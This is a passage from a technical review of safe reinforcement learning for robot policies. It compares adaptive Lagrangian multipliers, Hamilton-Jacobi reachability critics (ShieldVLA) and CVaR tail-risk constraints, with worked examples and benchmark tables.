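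### How far SafeDojo's multiplier can move

SafeDojo's multiplier starts at 0.2 with a step size of 0.05, and training runs for only 20 to 100 policy updates. Because the cost always lies between 0 and 1, the multiplier can rise by at most $0.05 \times (1 - 0.2) = 0.04$ per update and fall by at most $0.05 \times 0.2 = 0.01$. If the average cost stayed constant throughout a run, the multiplier would end up as follows:

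| Average predicted cost | Change per update | After 20 updates | After 100 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (long, certain contact in every rollout) | +0.040 | 1.00 | 4.20 |
| 0.4 (twice the budget) | +0.010 | 0.40 | 1.20 |
| 0.101 (the value at the selected checkpoint) | −0.005 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0 | −0.010 | 0 | 0 |

If the cost stayed at the selected checkpoint's level, the multiplier would fall by about 0.1 in a 20-update run. In a 100-update run, it would reach zero after about 40 updates, and the policy would then train on the task reward alone until the cost rose back above the budget.

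The multiplier's starting value therefore matters a great deal. On one task, starting at 0.1 gave a safe success rate of 38 per cent, 0.2 gave 58, 0.3 gave 48 and 0.6 gave 26. A run that starts at 0.6 cannot get below 0.4 in 20 updates even if no rollout carries any risk, and at the checkpoint's cost it would need about 80 updates to reach 0.2. The team attributes the sensitivity to the small number of updates and the influence of early rollouts on the rest of training. Having so few updates also helps to explain why freezing the multiplier in the earlier single-task test lowered safe success by only two points.

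In runs this short, SafeDojo's multiplier works much like a hand-tuned fixed penalty, with some adjustment during training. SafeDojo's lead over SafeVLA in safe success on the benchmark's training-level obstacles may come more from its imagined rollouts and task-progress signal than from the constraint. SafeVLA is the better test of the adaptive rule because its multiplier has thousands of updates in which to change and its cost can exceed the budget by several violations at a time.

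## Correcting the policy only where safety is in doubt

An adaptive multiplier has one value for the whole task, so if it rises because the arm keeps touching a wine glass, it also affects training when the arm is half a metre from anything breakable. At a multiplier of 9, SafeVLA gives the task reward only a tenth of its full weight, even in states where no available action could do harm. Tayal and Nambi (2026), in *ShieldVLA*, argue that applying this trade-off in every state makes policies too cautious, especially on long tasks. Their method trains only on the task reward in states that a safety critic rates as safe, and only on safety in all other states.

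Averaging costs can also hide a single crash. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Ma and colleagues (2022) point out that a car has to keep a safe distance at every moment, not just on average. They also describe a car that is moving too fast to brake before it hits an obstacle. Its cost so far is zero because it hasn't hit anything yet, but a collision is certain. A method that corrects the policy only near danger has to recognise this situation before the collision.

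### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a technique from control theory, determines whether each state is feasible, meaning that some way of acting from then on keeps the system safe. A robot arm moving slowly three centimetres from a glass is in a feasible state because it can still stop, but at full speed in the same position it may not be able to stop in time.

The calculation starts from a safety margin $\ell(s)$, which is positive when a state respects the limit and negative when it breaks it. For the glass, the margin could be the distance to the arm minus the clearance that the designer wants. The safety value of a state is then

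$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{t \ge 0}\; \ell(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s$$

The minimum selects the worst moment of a rollout, and the maximum selects the policy whose worst moment is least bad. If $V(s)$ is zero or more, some policy never breaks the limit. If it is negative, every policy eventually does.

*Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes the technique as a formal verification method that engineers have applied to many small systems. The standard solvers can't handle larger systems because they divide the state space into a grid. In practice, this limits them to about five continuous variables, according to *Safety and Liveness Guarantees through Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (Hsu, Rubies-Royo and colleagues, 2021). An arm with seven joints has 14 variables, the position and speed of each joint, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have $10^{28}$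 points, even without including the glass.

Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, made it possible to learn an approximate safety value from experience instead. Their update, or backup, estimates the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ from the value of the state $s'$ that follows:

$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s) + \gamma\, \min\Big\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big\}$$

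Suppose the margin is 0.5 now, the best value available from the next state is −0.2, and the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. Then

$$Q = 0.1 \times 0.5 + 0.9 \times \min(0.5,\, -0.2) = 0.05 - 0.18 = -0.13$$

The robot is well within the limit now, but the value is negative because the action leads to a state from which a violation will follow.

A critic that adds up costs would also give some warning here. The cost at this step is zero, but a violation of 0.2 at the next step would add $0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.18$ to the sum. The two critics differ in how they treat safe states and repeated violations. A sum of costs cannot be negative, so every perfectly safe state should score exactly zero. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning with Feasibility-Guided Diffusion Model* that a network with approximation errors will rarely output exactly zero. The safety value can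 be positive or negative, so it distinguishes a comfortable margin of 0.5 from a narrow one of 0.02.

*Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) keeps the sum of violations inside a reachability method because the sum reflects both how large violations are and how often they occur. The safety value, by contrast, depends only on the worst moment, so it is much the same whether the robot presses on the glass for three steps or equally hard for thirty.

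### What the discount does to the warning

Without the discount, the backup has false solutions. For example, a critic that assigned −5 to every state would satisfy the equation as long as no margin was below −5. A discount below 1 shrinks the error with each round of updating, so training has only one solution to converge on. Hsu and colleagues interpret $\gamma$ as the probability that the episode continues. Under this interpretation, −0.13 is an average over a 10 per cent chance that the episode ends now, with a margin of 0.5, and a 90 per cent chance that the robot continues into unsafe states.

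The same averaging weakens the warning as it travels back in time. In the example, let the margin also be 0.5 in each earlier state, and suppose that none of them offers a way out:

| Steps before the state worth −0.2 | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.2) | −0.130 |
| 2 | 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.130) | −0.067 |
| 3 | 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.067) | −0.010 |
| 4 | 0.05 + 0.9 × (−0.010) | +0.041 |

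Four steps before an unavoidable failure, the critic rates the state as safe. With the same margins, a discount of 0.95 gives six steps of warning and a discount of 0.99 gives 33. ShieldVLA uses 0.95 on one of its benchmarks, a wheeled robot that chooses an action every 0.1 seconds, so the warning in this example would come 0.6 seconds ahead, or 60 centimetres at the robot's top speed of one metre per second.

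Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning*, criticise this backup because its discount is inserted by hand rather than derived from an objective over whole trajectories, and because it isn't guaranteed to converge to the exact solution once a network approximates the values. One alternative that keeps the sign exact comes from El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), who discount the margin itself in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, so that a violation $t$ steps away counts as $\gamma^t \ell(s_t)$. Because $\gamma^t$ is positive, discounting cannot turn a violation into a safe margin. They also prove that a matching backup converges to the correct solution.

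Tayal and Nambi define their safety value with this second formula but train with Fisac and colleagues' backup, which converges to a different value. Switching to the exact backup would leave no positive range in which to set the safety buffer that ShieldVLA relies on, because over a long horizon $\gamma^t$ shrinks towards zero, and so does the value of every feasible state.

### How ShieldVLA trains

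Splitting the objective by region predates VLAs. Yu and colleagues maximised reward in feasible states and minimised the worst violation in infeasible ones, and Zheng and colleagues did the same with a fixed data set. Tayal and Nambi apply the split to fine-tuning pretrained robot policies.

Each round of training begins with fresh rollouts in a simulator. A vision-language model rates the hazards in every camera frame, and the calibrated rating serves as the margin $\ell$. The rollouts go into a replay buffer that holds up to 500,000 steps, and the safety critic takes four gradient steps on random batches from it. PPO updates the policy using only the latest rollouts, which may contain few unsafe moments, but the buffer lets the critic keep learning from earlier unsafe moments.

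The critic then sorts the observations. If $\bar{a}(o)$ is the policy's mean action for observation $o$, the gate is

$$\zeta(o) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } Q(o, \bar{a}(o)) > \delta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the threshold $\delta$ is a small buffer against errors in the critic, between 0.05 and 0.2 depending on the benchmark. The policy minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\zeta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{reward}} + \beta\,(1-\zeta)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}}\,\big], \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{safety}} = -Q(o, \bar{a}(o))$$

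In a feasible state, the first term is the ordinary PPO loss on the task reward, with no safety penalty. In a flagged state, the reward has no influence, and the policy follows the critic's gradient instead. If moving the wrist a centimetre to the left would raise the critic's value, training shifts the policy's action to the left, even if no rollout has tried that movement. The correction is only as accurate as the critic's gradient. It also assumes continuous actions, since a policy that picks from a list of 20 moves has no mean action to shift.

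The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the safety term and follows the multiplier rule from the previous approach, but is kept between 0.5 and 15. After training, developers can discard the critic and deploy the policy alone, whereas methods that override risky actions at run time need a critic during deployment.

### Results on five benchmarks

Tayal and Nambi compared ShieldVLA with task-only fine-tuning, SafeVLA and VisionCBF, an earlier method that filters the actions of a fixed policy. They count a success only when the robot reaches its goal without a safety violation. Each cell below gives the success rate, followed by the average cumulative cost over 200 evaluation rollouts.

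| Benchmark | Task only | SafeVLA | VisionCBF | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dubins-VL (a simple simulated car avoids round obstacles) | 8% / 45.7 | 22% / 2.66 | 18% / 1.31 | 32% / 1.30 |
| TurtleBot-Nav (a wheeled robot drives to a coloured ball) | 30% / 22.2 | 34% / 14.6 | 38% / 12.1 | 54% / 6.90 |
| Safety-CHORES Nav (SafeVLA's object-finding task) | 45% / 13.2 | 59% / 1.82 | 24% / 1.22 | 68% / 1.44 |
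| Safety-CHORES Fetch (SafeVLA's fetching task) | 15% / 14.1 | 34% / 8.98 | 18% / 6.34 | 49% / 5.50 |
| Franka-Reach (an arm reaches past an upright cylinder) | 10% / 45.0 | 34% / 13.4 | 29% / 6.80 | 45% / 3.50 |

ShieldVLA is reported to lower cost by 57 per cent and raise success by 0.13 on average compared with SafeVLA. The table supports the success figure, but the cost reductions on the five benchmarks are 51, 53, 21, 39 and 74 per cent, which average 47 per cent. Comparing total costs gives a reduction of 55 per cent, but benchmarks with large costs dominate the totals, and the benchmarks measure cost in different units.

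ShieldVLA still has a higher success rate and a lower cost than SafeVLA on every benchmark. Three training runs with different random seeds gave similar results, although on Safety-CHORES Nav the gap in cost is 0.38 and the standard deviation between runs is 0.23. VisionCBF had a lower cost there, at 1.22, but completed only 24 per cent of the tasks safely. With the wheeled robot, VisionCBF also beat SafeVLA on both measures, so SafeVLA was not always the strongest baseline.

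The two Safety-CHORES comparisons are hard to interpret because SafeVLA's costs may reflect the budgets it was trained to meet. The budgets were 2.32 for finding and 8.67 for fetching. If SafeVLA was trained to these budgets, its costs of 1.82 and 8.98 roughly met them, and its training gave no incentive to reduce the fetching cost to ShieldVLA's 5.50. With a tighter budget, SafeVLA might also have reached that cost, with an unknown loss in success. Showing that a gate gives a better trade-off required comparing ShieldVLA with this more tightly constrained SafeVLA.

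Dubins-VL is not a test of a VLA, since its controller is a small custom network, but it is the only benchmark where a critic trained on true distances was available for comparison. That version reached 38 per cent success at a cost of 1.13, against ShieldVLA's 32 per cent and 1.30, so errors in the estimated margins seem to have had a modest effect. Tayal and Nambi also varied the threshold on this benchmark:

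| Threshold $\delta$ | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42% | 4.24 |
| 0.05 | 46% | 0.82 |
| 0.10 | 43% | 0.57 |
| 0.15 | 41% | 0.08 |

Adding a small buffer cut the safety cost by four fifths and slightly raised success, which is consistent with a critic that tends to detect danger too late. At the default buffer of 0.2, success was 37 per cent in this test but 32 per cent in the main results, and the accompanying text describes a cost of zero where the main results give 1.30. These discrepancies suggest treating the Dubins-VL figures as approximate.

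### Does the gate or the critic do the work?

ShieldVLA differs from SafeVLA in both its critic and its gate, so the main results cannot say which one helps. Tayal and Nambi separated them on TurtleBot-Nav by keeping the critic and replacing the gate with a penalty:

| Method on TurtleBot-Nav | Success | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| SafeVLA | 34% | 14.6 |
| Same critic as ShieldVLA, used as a penalty | 33% | 7.80 |
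| ShieldVLA with the gate | 54% | 6.90 |

Using the critic as a penalty accounts for 6.8 of the 7.7 total reduction in cost. The gate contributes only the remaining 0.9, but it accounts for the entire 21-point gain in success. That gain is too large to be due to chance in 200 rollouts, though it comes from a single benchmark.

At first sight, this supports the claim that penalties make policies timid. But the penalty in this test was

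$$\lambda \max\big(0,\; -Q(o, \bar{a}(o))\big)$$

which is zero wherever the critic's value is zero or more. In states that the critic rates as clearly safe, both versions therefore train on the task reward alone. They differ in risky states, where the penalised policy still pursues reward and the gated one does not, and in the narrow band between 0 and the threshold of 0.1, where only the gated policy receives a safety correction.

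The experiment measures the combined effect of dropping the reward in unsafe states and intervening slightly earlier. Both changes could raise the success rate as defined here, because a policy that still earns reward for progress may commit a small violation to reach the ball, and a single violation makes the rollout count as a failure. The experiment does not show that a penalty in safe states makes a policy overly cautious. Testing that would require a third version that applies a cost penalty in every state, with the same critic and threshold.

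### Whose safety does the critic measure?

Fisac and colleagues' backup uses the value of the best next action, $\max_{a'} Q(s', a')$. ShieldVLA computes this maximum on the two Safety-CHORES benchmarks, which have 20 discrete actions, by evaluating every action. On the three benchmarks with continuous actions, it uses the current policy's next action instead, taking the mean action on Dubins-VL and TurtleBot-Nav and a random draw from the policy on Franka-Reach.

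Yu and colleagues proved that, without a discount, a critic trained with the policy's own action in the backup learns the worst margin that this particular policy will reach. So a negative value means that the current policy will become unsafe, though a different policy might not. Suppose that early in training the policy always reaches straight across the table. When the arm is still 15 centimetres from the glass and moving slowly, it has room to go around, so the state is feasible. The critic can still give this state a negative value, and the gate then removes the task reward even though the robot could have completed the task safely. The gate may therefore be overcautious when the policy is poor, which is the fault that Tayal and Nambi find in multipliers.

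There are good reasons for this choice. If the robot is about to hit the glass, the policy needs correcting whether or not a better policy could have avoided the collision, and as the policy improves, the set of states from which it stays safe should grow. Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Feasible Policy Iteration for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, proved that this set never shrinks and eventually reaches its maximum if training alternates between evaluating the policy and improving it region by region. Their proof assumes a finite number of states, deterministic dynamics and exact evaluation. ShieldVLA uses camera images, a learned critic and four gradient steps per round, so the proof gives some reason to expect the same result but does not guarantee it.

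Zheng and colleagues approximate the best action without searching a continuous range. They train a second network to predict the safety value of a state from the actions recorded in the data, using an asymmetric loss that pulls the prediction towards the safest of those actions. ShieldVLA could do something similar with its replay buffer, but the result would still depend on the data. If no rollout went round the glass, the network would have no evidence that going round is possible.

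Taking the maximum may make the critic overrate safety on the two Safety-CHORES tasks, because the highest of 20 noisy estimates is usually too high. This could explain why ShieldVLA's percentage reductions in cost were smallest on those tasks, but the robots, budgets and scenes also differ. On Franka-Reach, ShieldVLA trained two critics and used the lower estimate to guard against overrating safety.

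The earlier methods of Yu and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues require the policy to stay safe in feasible states while it maximises reward, but ShieldVLA does not. If the policy's mean action passes the glass safely, the gate is open, and PPO reinforces any sampled action that finishes sooner, including one that cuts closer to the glass. The mean action drifts towards the glass until the critic's value falls to the threshold, and then the safety term pushes it back. A policy trained like this will tend to settle near the edge of what the critic accepts, so the robot's clearance from the glass depends on the threshold and on the critic's accuracy near that edge. Tayal and Nambi acknowledge that the critic can learn the edge only where the policy's rollouts visit it, and that where unsafe events are very rare, the threshold effectively has to be tuned by hand.

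### The average budget inside the gate

The gate controls where the safety term applies, but the term's strength still depends on average cost, so some drawbacks of using an average remain. If breakages are rare enough to keep the average within the budget, $\beta$ falls. Unlike a multiplier that can reach zero, $\beta$ has a lower limit of 0.5, which keeps some correction in place, but that limit isn't based on an acceptable level of harm.

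Training also did not always end within the budget. The measured cost was 6.90 against a budget of 3.0 on TurtleBot-Nav, and 3.50 against a budget of 2.0 on Franka-Reach. Part of the TurtleBot-Nav gap may come from rollout length, since training rollouts stopped after 100 steps and evaluation rollouts could run for 400. On Franka-Reach, both had a limit of 400 steps. With a step size of 0.01, an excess of 1.5 on that task raises the coefficient $\beta$ by only 0.015 per update, which may have been too slow to matter.

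The safety term also affects the policy in unflagged states, even though the loss contains no penalty there, because one network chooses the action in every state. A change of weights that moves the wrist away from the glass can alter how the arm moves elsewhere. If the gate flags one observation in ten and the safety and reward gradients are equally large, then with $\beta$ at its upper limit of 15, the safety term has a weight of $15 \times 0.1 = 1.5$ in the combined update, against 0.9 for the reward. A small number of flagged observations can therefore dominate the training of the whole policy.

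## Limiting the worst outcomes instead of the average

SafeVLA's multiplier responds to average cost, which can hide a rare disaster. Suppose two policies fetch the mug. The first touches the wine glass for one step in every rollout. The second never touches it in 99 rollouts out of 100, but in the other it pins the glass against the wall for 100 steps. Both average one unit of cost per rollout, so a budget of 1 accepts both. He, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* that average budgets limit how often unsafe events happen overall but give no control over the rare and serious ones.

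Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes. The 95 per cent CVaR averages the five highest-cost rollouts in every hundred. For the first policy, all five have a cost of 1, so the CVaR is 1. For the second, one has a cost of 100 and the other four have a cost of 0, so the CVaR is 20.

### Computing CVaR with a threshold

Sorting rollouts works for measuring CVaR but is awkward for training. R. T. Rockafellar and S. Uryasev gave a more convenient form in 2000. If $C$ is the cumulative cost of a rollout and $\alpha$ is the level, here 0.95, then

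$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_{u}\Big\{\, u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-u)^+\big] \Big\}$$

where $(C-u)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds a threshold $u$, or zero if it does not. At the 95 per cent level, the factor in front of the average excess is 20. Trying a few thresholds on the two policies gives:

| Threshold *u* | Light touch in every rollout | Disaster in one rollout of 100 |
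|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 + 20 × 1 = 20 | 0 + 20 × 1 = **20** |
| 1 | 1 + 20 × 0 = **1** | 1 + 20 × 0.99 = 20.8 |
| 10 | 10 + 20 × 0 = 10 | 10 + 20 × 0.9 = 28 |

The smallest value in each column is the CVaR. The threshold that produces it is the 95th percentile of cost, called the value at risk. The value at risk alone would be a poor safety limit, because it is 0 for the policy with the disasters and 1 for the other.

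The row for $u = 0$ also shows that, when costs are never negative, the 95 per cent CVaR cannot exceed 20 times the average, so an average budget loosely limits the tail. An average budget of 0.1 would keep the CVaR at or below 2, but it would also rule out the policy with the light touches, whose CVaR is 1. A CVaR constraint is useful when frequent light contact is acceptable but rare heavy contact is not.

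### Two variables to adjust during training

The constrained problem now asks for the highest average reward with $\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) \le d$. Putting the formula above into the Lagrangian gives

$$\max_{\pi,\,u}\;\min_{\lambda \ge 0}\;\; J_R(\pi) - \lambda\Big(u + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[(C-u)^+\big] - d\Big)$$

Training has to adjust two numbers alongside the policy, the multiplier $\lambda$ and the threshold $u$. Their gradient updates, with step sizes $\eta_\lambda$ and $\eta_u$, are

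$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\, \lambda + \eta_\lambda(\widehat{\text{CVaR}} - d)\big), \qquad u \leftarrow u + \eta_u\,\lambda\Big(\frac{\hat{P}(C > u)}{1-\alpha} - 1\Big)$$

where $\widehat{\text{CVaR}}$ is the bracketed estimate at the current threshold and $\hat{P}(C > u)$ is the share of recent rollouts that cost more than $u$. The threshold rises while more than 5 per cent of rollouts exceed it and falls while fewer do, so it tracks the 95th percentile. Strictly, $u$ belongs to the maximising side with the policy, but in code it behaves like a second multiplier.

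Suppose that in a batch of 100 rollouts, 94 leave the glass alone, four graze it for 3 steps and two lean on it for 40 steps. The average cost is 0.92, within a budget of 1. The threshold settles at 3 and the CVaR is $3 + 20 \times 0.74 = 17.8$. The four grazes do not exceed the threshold, so they incur no penalty. Each of the two bad rollouts incurs a penalty of $20 \times 37\lambda = 740\lambda$, compared with $40\lambda$ under an average budget with the same multiplier.

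Under this penalty, unlike under an average budget, the best action depends on how much cost the rollout has already accumulated. With a threshold of 3, the second step of contact in a rollout adds no penalty, while the fourth adds a very large one. He and colleagues therefore give the policy an extra input, a running allowance that starts at $u$ and shrinks with each unit of cost. A VLA that receives only camera images, an instruction and joint angles has no such input.

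### Worst rollouts or worst steps

A designer can apply the same formula to single steps instead of whole rollouts. In *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025) pool the steps of all rollouts, discounting later steps as usual, and constrain the worst few per cent. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that each combine a threshold with an adjusted average. The paper uses one member of this family, CVaR, throughout.

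Applying CVaR to individual steps has a theoretical advantage over applying it to whole rollouts. Once the threshold is fixed, the problem is an ordinary constrained one with a modified reward at each step, so the zero-duality-gap theorem for average costs applies. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues show that their Lagrangian is exact if, for a range of thresholds around the best one, some policy stays strictly within the limits. They note that earlier work on whole rollouts did not establish a comparable link between the constrained problem and its Lagrangian. The per-step method is also simple to run, since any standard algorithm can train the policy on the modified reward.

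But a constraint on steps can miss the kind of disaster in the opening example. Let each rollout there last 200 steps, and compare four ways of measuring the cost, including SafeDojo's average over the 16 riskiest steps of a rollout:

| Measure (ignoring discounting) | Light touch in every rollout | Disaster in one rollout of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cumulative cost | 1 | 1 |
| 16 worst steps of each rollout, averaged over rollouts | 0.06 | 0.01 |
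| Worst 5 per cent of all steps, pooled | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Worst 5 per cent of rollouts | 1 | 20 |

Only the last measure shows that the second policy is the dangerous one. By SafeDojo's measure, the second policy is about six times safer than the first, because that measure averages over the worst steps but then takes a plain mean over rollouts.

The tie in the third row follows from the binary costs. If the cost at each step is either 0 or 1 and a share $p$ of steps are violations, the CVaR over the worst 5 per cent of steps is $p/0.05$, up to a maximum of 1. Limiting this CVaR to 0.2 allows violations in at most 1 per cent of steps, which is equivalent to an average-cost budget of 0.01. Step-level CVaR differs from an average-cost budget when costs are graded. For example, a limit on the worst 5 per cent of gripper forces would distinguish one 100-newton squeeze from a hundred 1-newton touches.

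Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues tested both kinds of cost in simulation. In the graded tests, the cost was a walking robot's speed, with random noise added to its actions. The learned threshold matched the upper tail of the speeds that the trained robot reached, as the theory predicts. In the navigation tests, the cost was 0 or 1, and a simple point robot finished with these results:

| Task | Cost, reward-only PPO | Cost, CVaR constraint | Reward, reward-only PPO | Reward, CVaR constraint |
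|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.76 | 0.0 | 24.29 | 2.58 |
| Circle | 206.74 | 0.0 | 60.18 | 39.19 |
| Goal | 45.09 | 0.0 | 21.89 | 13.56 |
| Push | 38.48 | 0.0 | 0.93 | 2.42 |

The robot lost about nine tenths of its reward on the Button task and gained some on the Push task, but it was compared only with a policy that had no constraint. By the argument above, a tight budget on the average of the same 0-or-1 cost should be able to produce similar behaviour. The results on these four tasks therefore give little reason to constrain CVaR rather than the average.

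### CVaR on a legged robot

*Risk-Aware Reinforcement Learning with Bandit-Based Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (Zeng and Dixit, 2025) applies the idea to a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2. It constrains the CVaR of reward and uses no separate safety cost, so the tail consists of the attempts with the lowest reward, such as those in which the robot falls. Zeng and Dixit chose a constraint over the more common approach of maximising the CVaR directly because a policy trained only on its worst attempts learns little from its successes.

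The algorithm is PPO with the two extra variables and a clipped penalty, so that one terrible rollout cannot produce an enormous update. At each iteration, it moves the limit towards the current value at risk of the reward. Because the value at risk is never below the CVaR, the constraint keeps putting pressure on the policy. This steadily improves the worst attempts, but the designer can no longer set a fixed level of tolerable harm, which is the main attraction of a budget.

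They trained policies on flat ground in simulation, each concerned with a different share of worst attempts, and tried two of them and an ordinary PPO policy on the real robot. Success rates were:

| Surface | Worst 5 per cent | Worst 25 per cent | Ordinary PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Ramp | 55% | 70% | 30% |
| Turf with hidden soft cones | 85% | 60% | 55% |

Both tail-constrained policies beat ordinary PPO on the unfamiliar surfaces, but neither was best on both. The most cautious policy took short steps and often failed to climb the ramp. In simulation, ordinary PPO did best in two of eight altered environments. The samples are also small. Zeng and Dixit report 15 trials for each policy and surface, although rates such as 55 and 85 per cent are possible with 20 trials but not with 15. If there were 20, the two tail-constrained policies differed by three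 trials on the ramp.

Because no single level of caution suited every surface, Zeng and Dixit added a procedure that tries each policy on the current surface and increasingly picks the one that earns the most reward. On the turf, it dropped the most cautious policy, which had stayed upright most often but earned less reward per second. They acknowledge that the procedure does not account for the risk of failure or favour safer policies with low rewards.

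### CVaR for a wheeled robot among obstacles

VIA, by He and colleagues, constrains a safety cost over whole rollouts, which makes it the closest of the three methods to the constraint defined above. A small wheeled robot with a laser scanner drives to a goal in a simulated ten-metre arena with eight cylindrical obstacles. It incurs a cost of 1 for every step within 0.5 metres of an obstacle, and coming within 0.4 metres counts as a collision and ends the rollout. The constraint limits the average cost of the worst 10 per cent of rollouts to 10. A critic predicts the whole distribution of future cost as a set of quantiles, and the policy's penalty uses only the quantiles above its remaining cost allowance.

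They compared VIA with two methods that limit average cost (SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO), two earlier CVaR methods (WCSAC and CVaR-CPO), and TD3, the reward-only algorithm that all the others build on in this comparison. All figures except average cost are percentages.

| Method | What it limits | Success | Collisions | Average cost | Verified safe states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | Nothing | 76.7 | 15.0 | not given | 98.4 |
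| SAC-Lagrangian | Average cost | 64.0 | 36.0 | 3.52 | 94.3 |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0 | 4.0 | 1.17 | 97.4 |
| WCSAC | CVaR | 88.0 | 12.0 | 1.79 | 95.6 |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0 | 24.0 | 3.22 | 94.1 |
| VIA | CVaR | 98.3 | 1.7 | 1.52 | 99.1 |

VIA had the fewest collisions, but RCPO had fewer than either of the earlier CVaR methods. Whether a method constrained the average or the tail seems to have mattered less than how well it implemented that constraint. He and colleagues do not report the CVaR that any policy achieved, so the table cannot show whether VIA met its own constraint.

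One reason to doubt that the tail constraint itself explains VIA's result is the way cost adds up over a rollout. A robot that drives straight into a cylinder may spend only a few steps in the danger zone before the rollout ends, for a cost of 2 or 3, while one that creeps safely through a narrow gap can accumulate a cost of 20. The highest-cost rollouts are then the slow ones, so a limit on them doesn't target crashes.

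The second is the multiplier, which VIA raises when the threshold plus the plain average cost exceeds the limit. It uses this sum because He and colleagues consider their critic too unreliable here. In the opening example, at VIA's level of 90 per cent, the sum is 2 for the policy with the light touches, whose true CVaR is 1, and 1 for the policy with the disasters, whose true CVaR is 10. The penalty on the policy's actions is still based on the tail, but its strength depends on a sum that can rank the two policies in the wrong order.

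Results at other CVaR levels give the method some support. VIA's collision rate was 12 per cent when it targeted the worst 90 per cent of rollouts, which is nearly an average. The rate fell to 10 per cent when it targeted the worst half and to 1.7 per cent with the worst tenth.

The last column of the table comes from a check after training. For each state along a drive, the verification tool POLAR calculates the range of actions the network could output if every sensor reading were slightly wrong. The team then simulates nine actions from that range and calls the state safe if none leads to a collision during the next control step. This check covers only the outputs of one trained network over one step, whereas Hamilton-Jacobi reachability looks for a safe way to act from a state.

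He and colleagues argue that the check finds risks that average cost misses, since RCPO had the lowest average cost but a lower verified rate than VIA. The check also misses some risks. Plain TD3 had the second-highest verified rate but collided in 15 per cent of its runs. In 500 trials on a physical robot, VIA's collision rate rose from 1.7 to 8 per cent, while its verified rate barely changed, at 99.2 per cent. The method also needs very small networks. Each state takes 2.5 seconds to check even though VIA's hidden layers have only 26 units, so a VLA with billions of parameters is far too large to check this way.

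### The cost of complexity

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Fast, Tool-aware Collision Avoidance for Collaborative Robots*, considered CVaR for an arm that works near people, where a single bad outcome can do serious harm. They describe CVaR as effective for rare but critical events, but left it for future work because it is difficult to build critics that predict a whole distribution and to tune the risk level. They limited average costs instead, with separate limits for collisions, contact by the tool, tool-end speed and joint speed.

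The first difficulty is avoidable, since Zeng and Dixit needed only PPO's usual value network and the measured returns of rollouts. The second is harder to dismiss, because in their experiments the best level changed with the terrain. The method of Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues adds a third, because every update of the multiplier and threshold requires an approximately optimal policy for the current values. Their training runs lasted 5 to 18 million steps even for simple simulated bodies, and repeating such a search for a pretrained VLA would take a lot of computation.

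### Counting events that rarely happen

A training algorithm can respond only to the disasters that occur in its rollouts. If a policy breaks something in 1 per cent of rollouts, a batch of 100 contains no breakage with probability

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$$

In more than a third of such batches, the disaster policy from the opening example has a measured CVaR of 0, and the multiplier falls. Another 37 per cent contain one disaster, which gives an estimate of 20, and most of the rest contain two, which gives 40. The average has the same problem, with values of 0, 1 and 2 in these cases. But when routine contact is common, the average uses every rollout in the batch, while a 95 per cent CVaR uses only the worst one in twenty.

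Testing has a similar limit. If a policy has no violations in $n$ independent rollouts, the highest violation rate that is still compatible with that record at 95 per cent confidence solves $(1-p)^n = 0.05$, which gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

With 200 clean rollouts, the true violation rate could still be as high as 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a household robot that ran 50 errands a day would commit violations on about five errands a week. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, a team would need about 30,000 clean rollouts. For very small samples, the exact equation gives a slightly lower limit than $3/n$. Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues report zero costs averaged over the last ten episodes, but ten clean episodes are compatible with violations in as many as about a quarter of all attempts.

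Developers can make rare events more common in training by building hazardous scenes, as in SafeVLA. This gives the policy more of these events to learn from, but the violation rate in such scenes is no longer an estimate of the rate in an ordinary kitchen.

### Did average-cost training remove the tail anyway?

Zhang and colleagues' tests of SafeVLA suggest that limiting only average cost can also reduce the worst outcomes, which weakens the practical case for CVaR. No SafeVLA rollout had a cumulative cost above 10, and the highest cost was 1/35 of the highest under task-only training.

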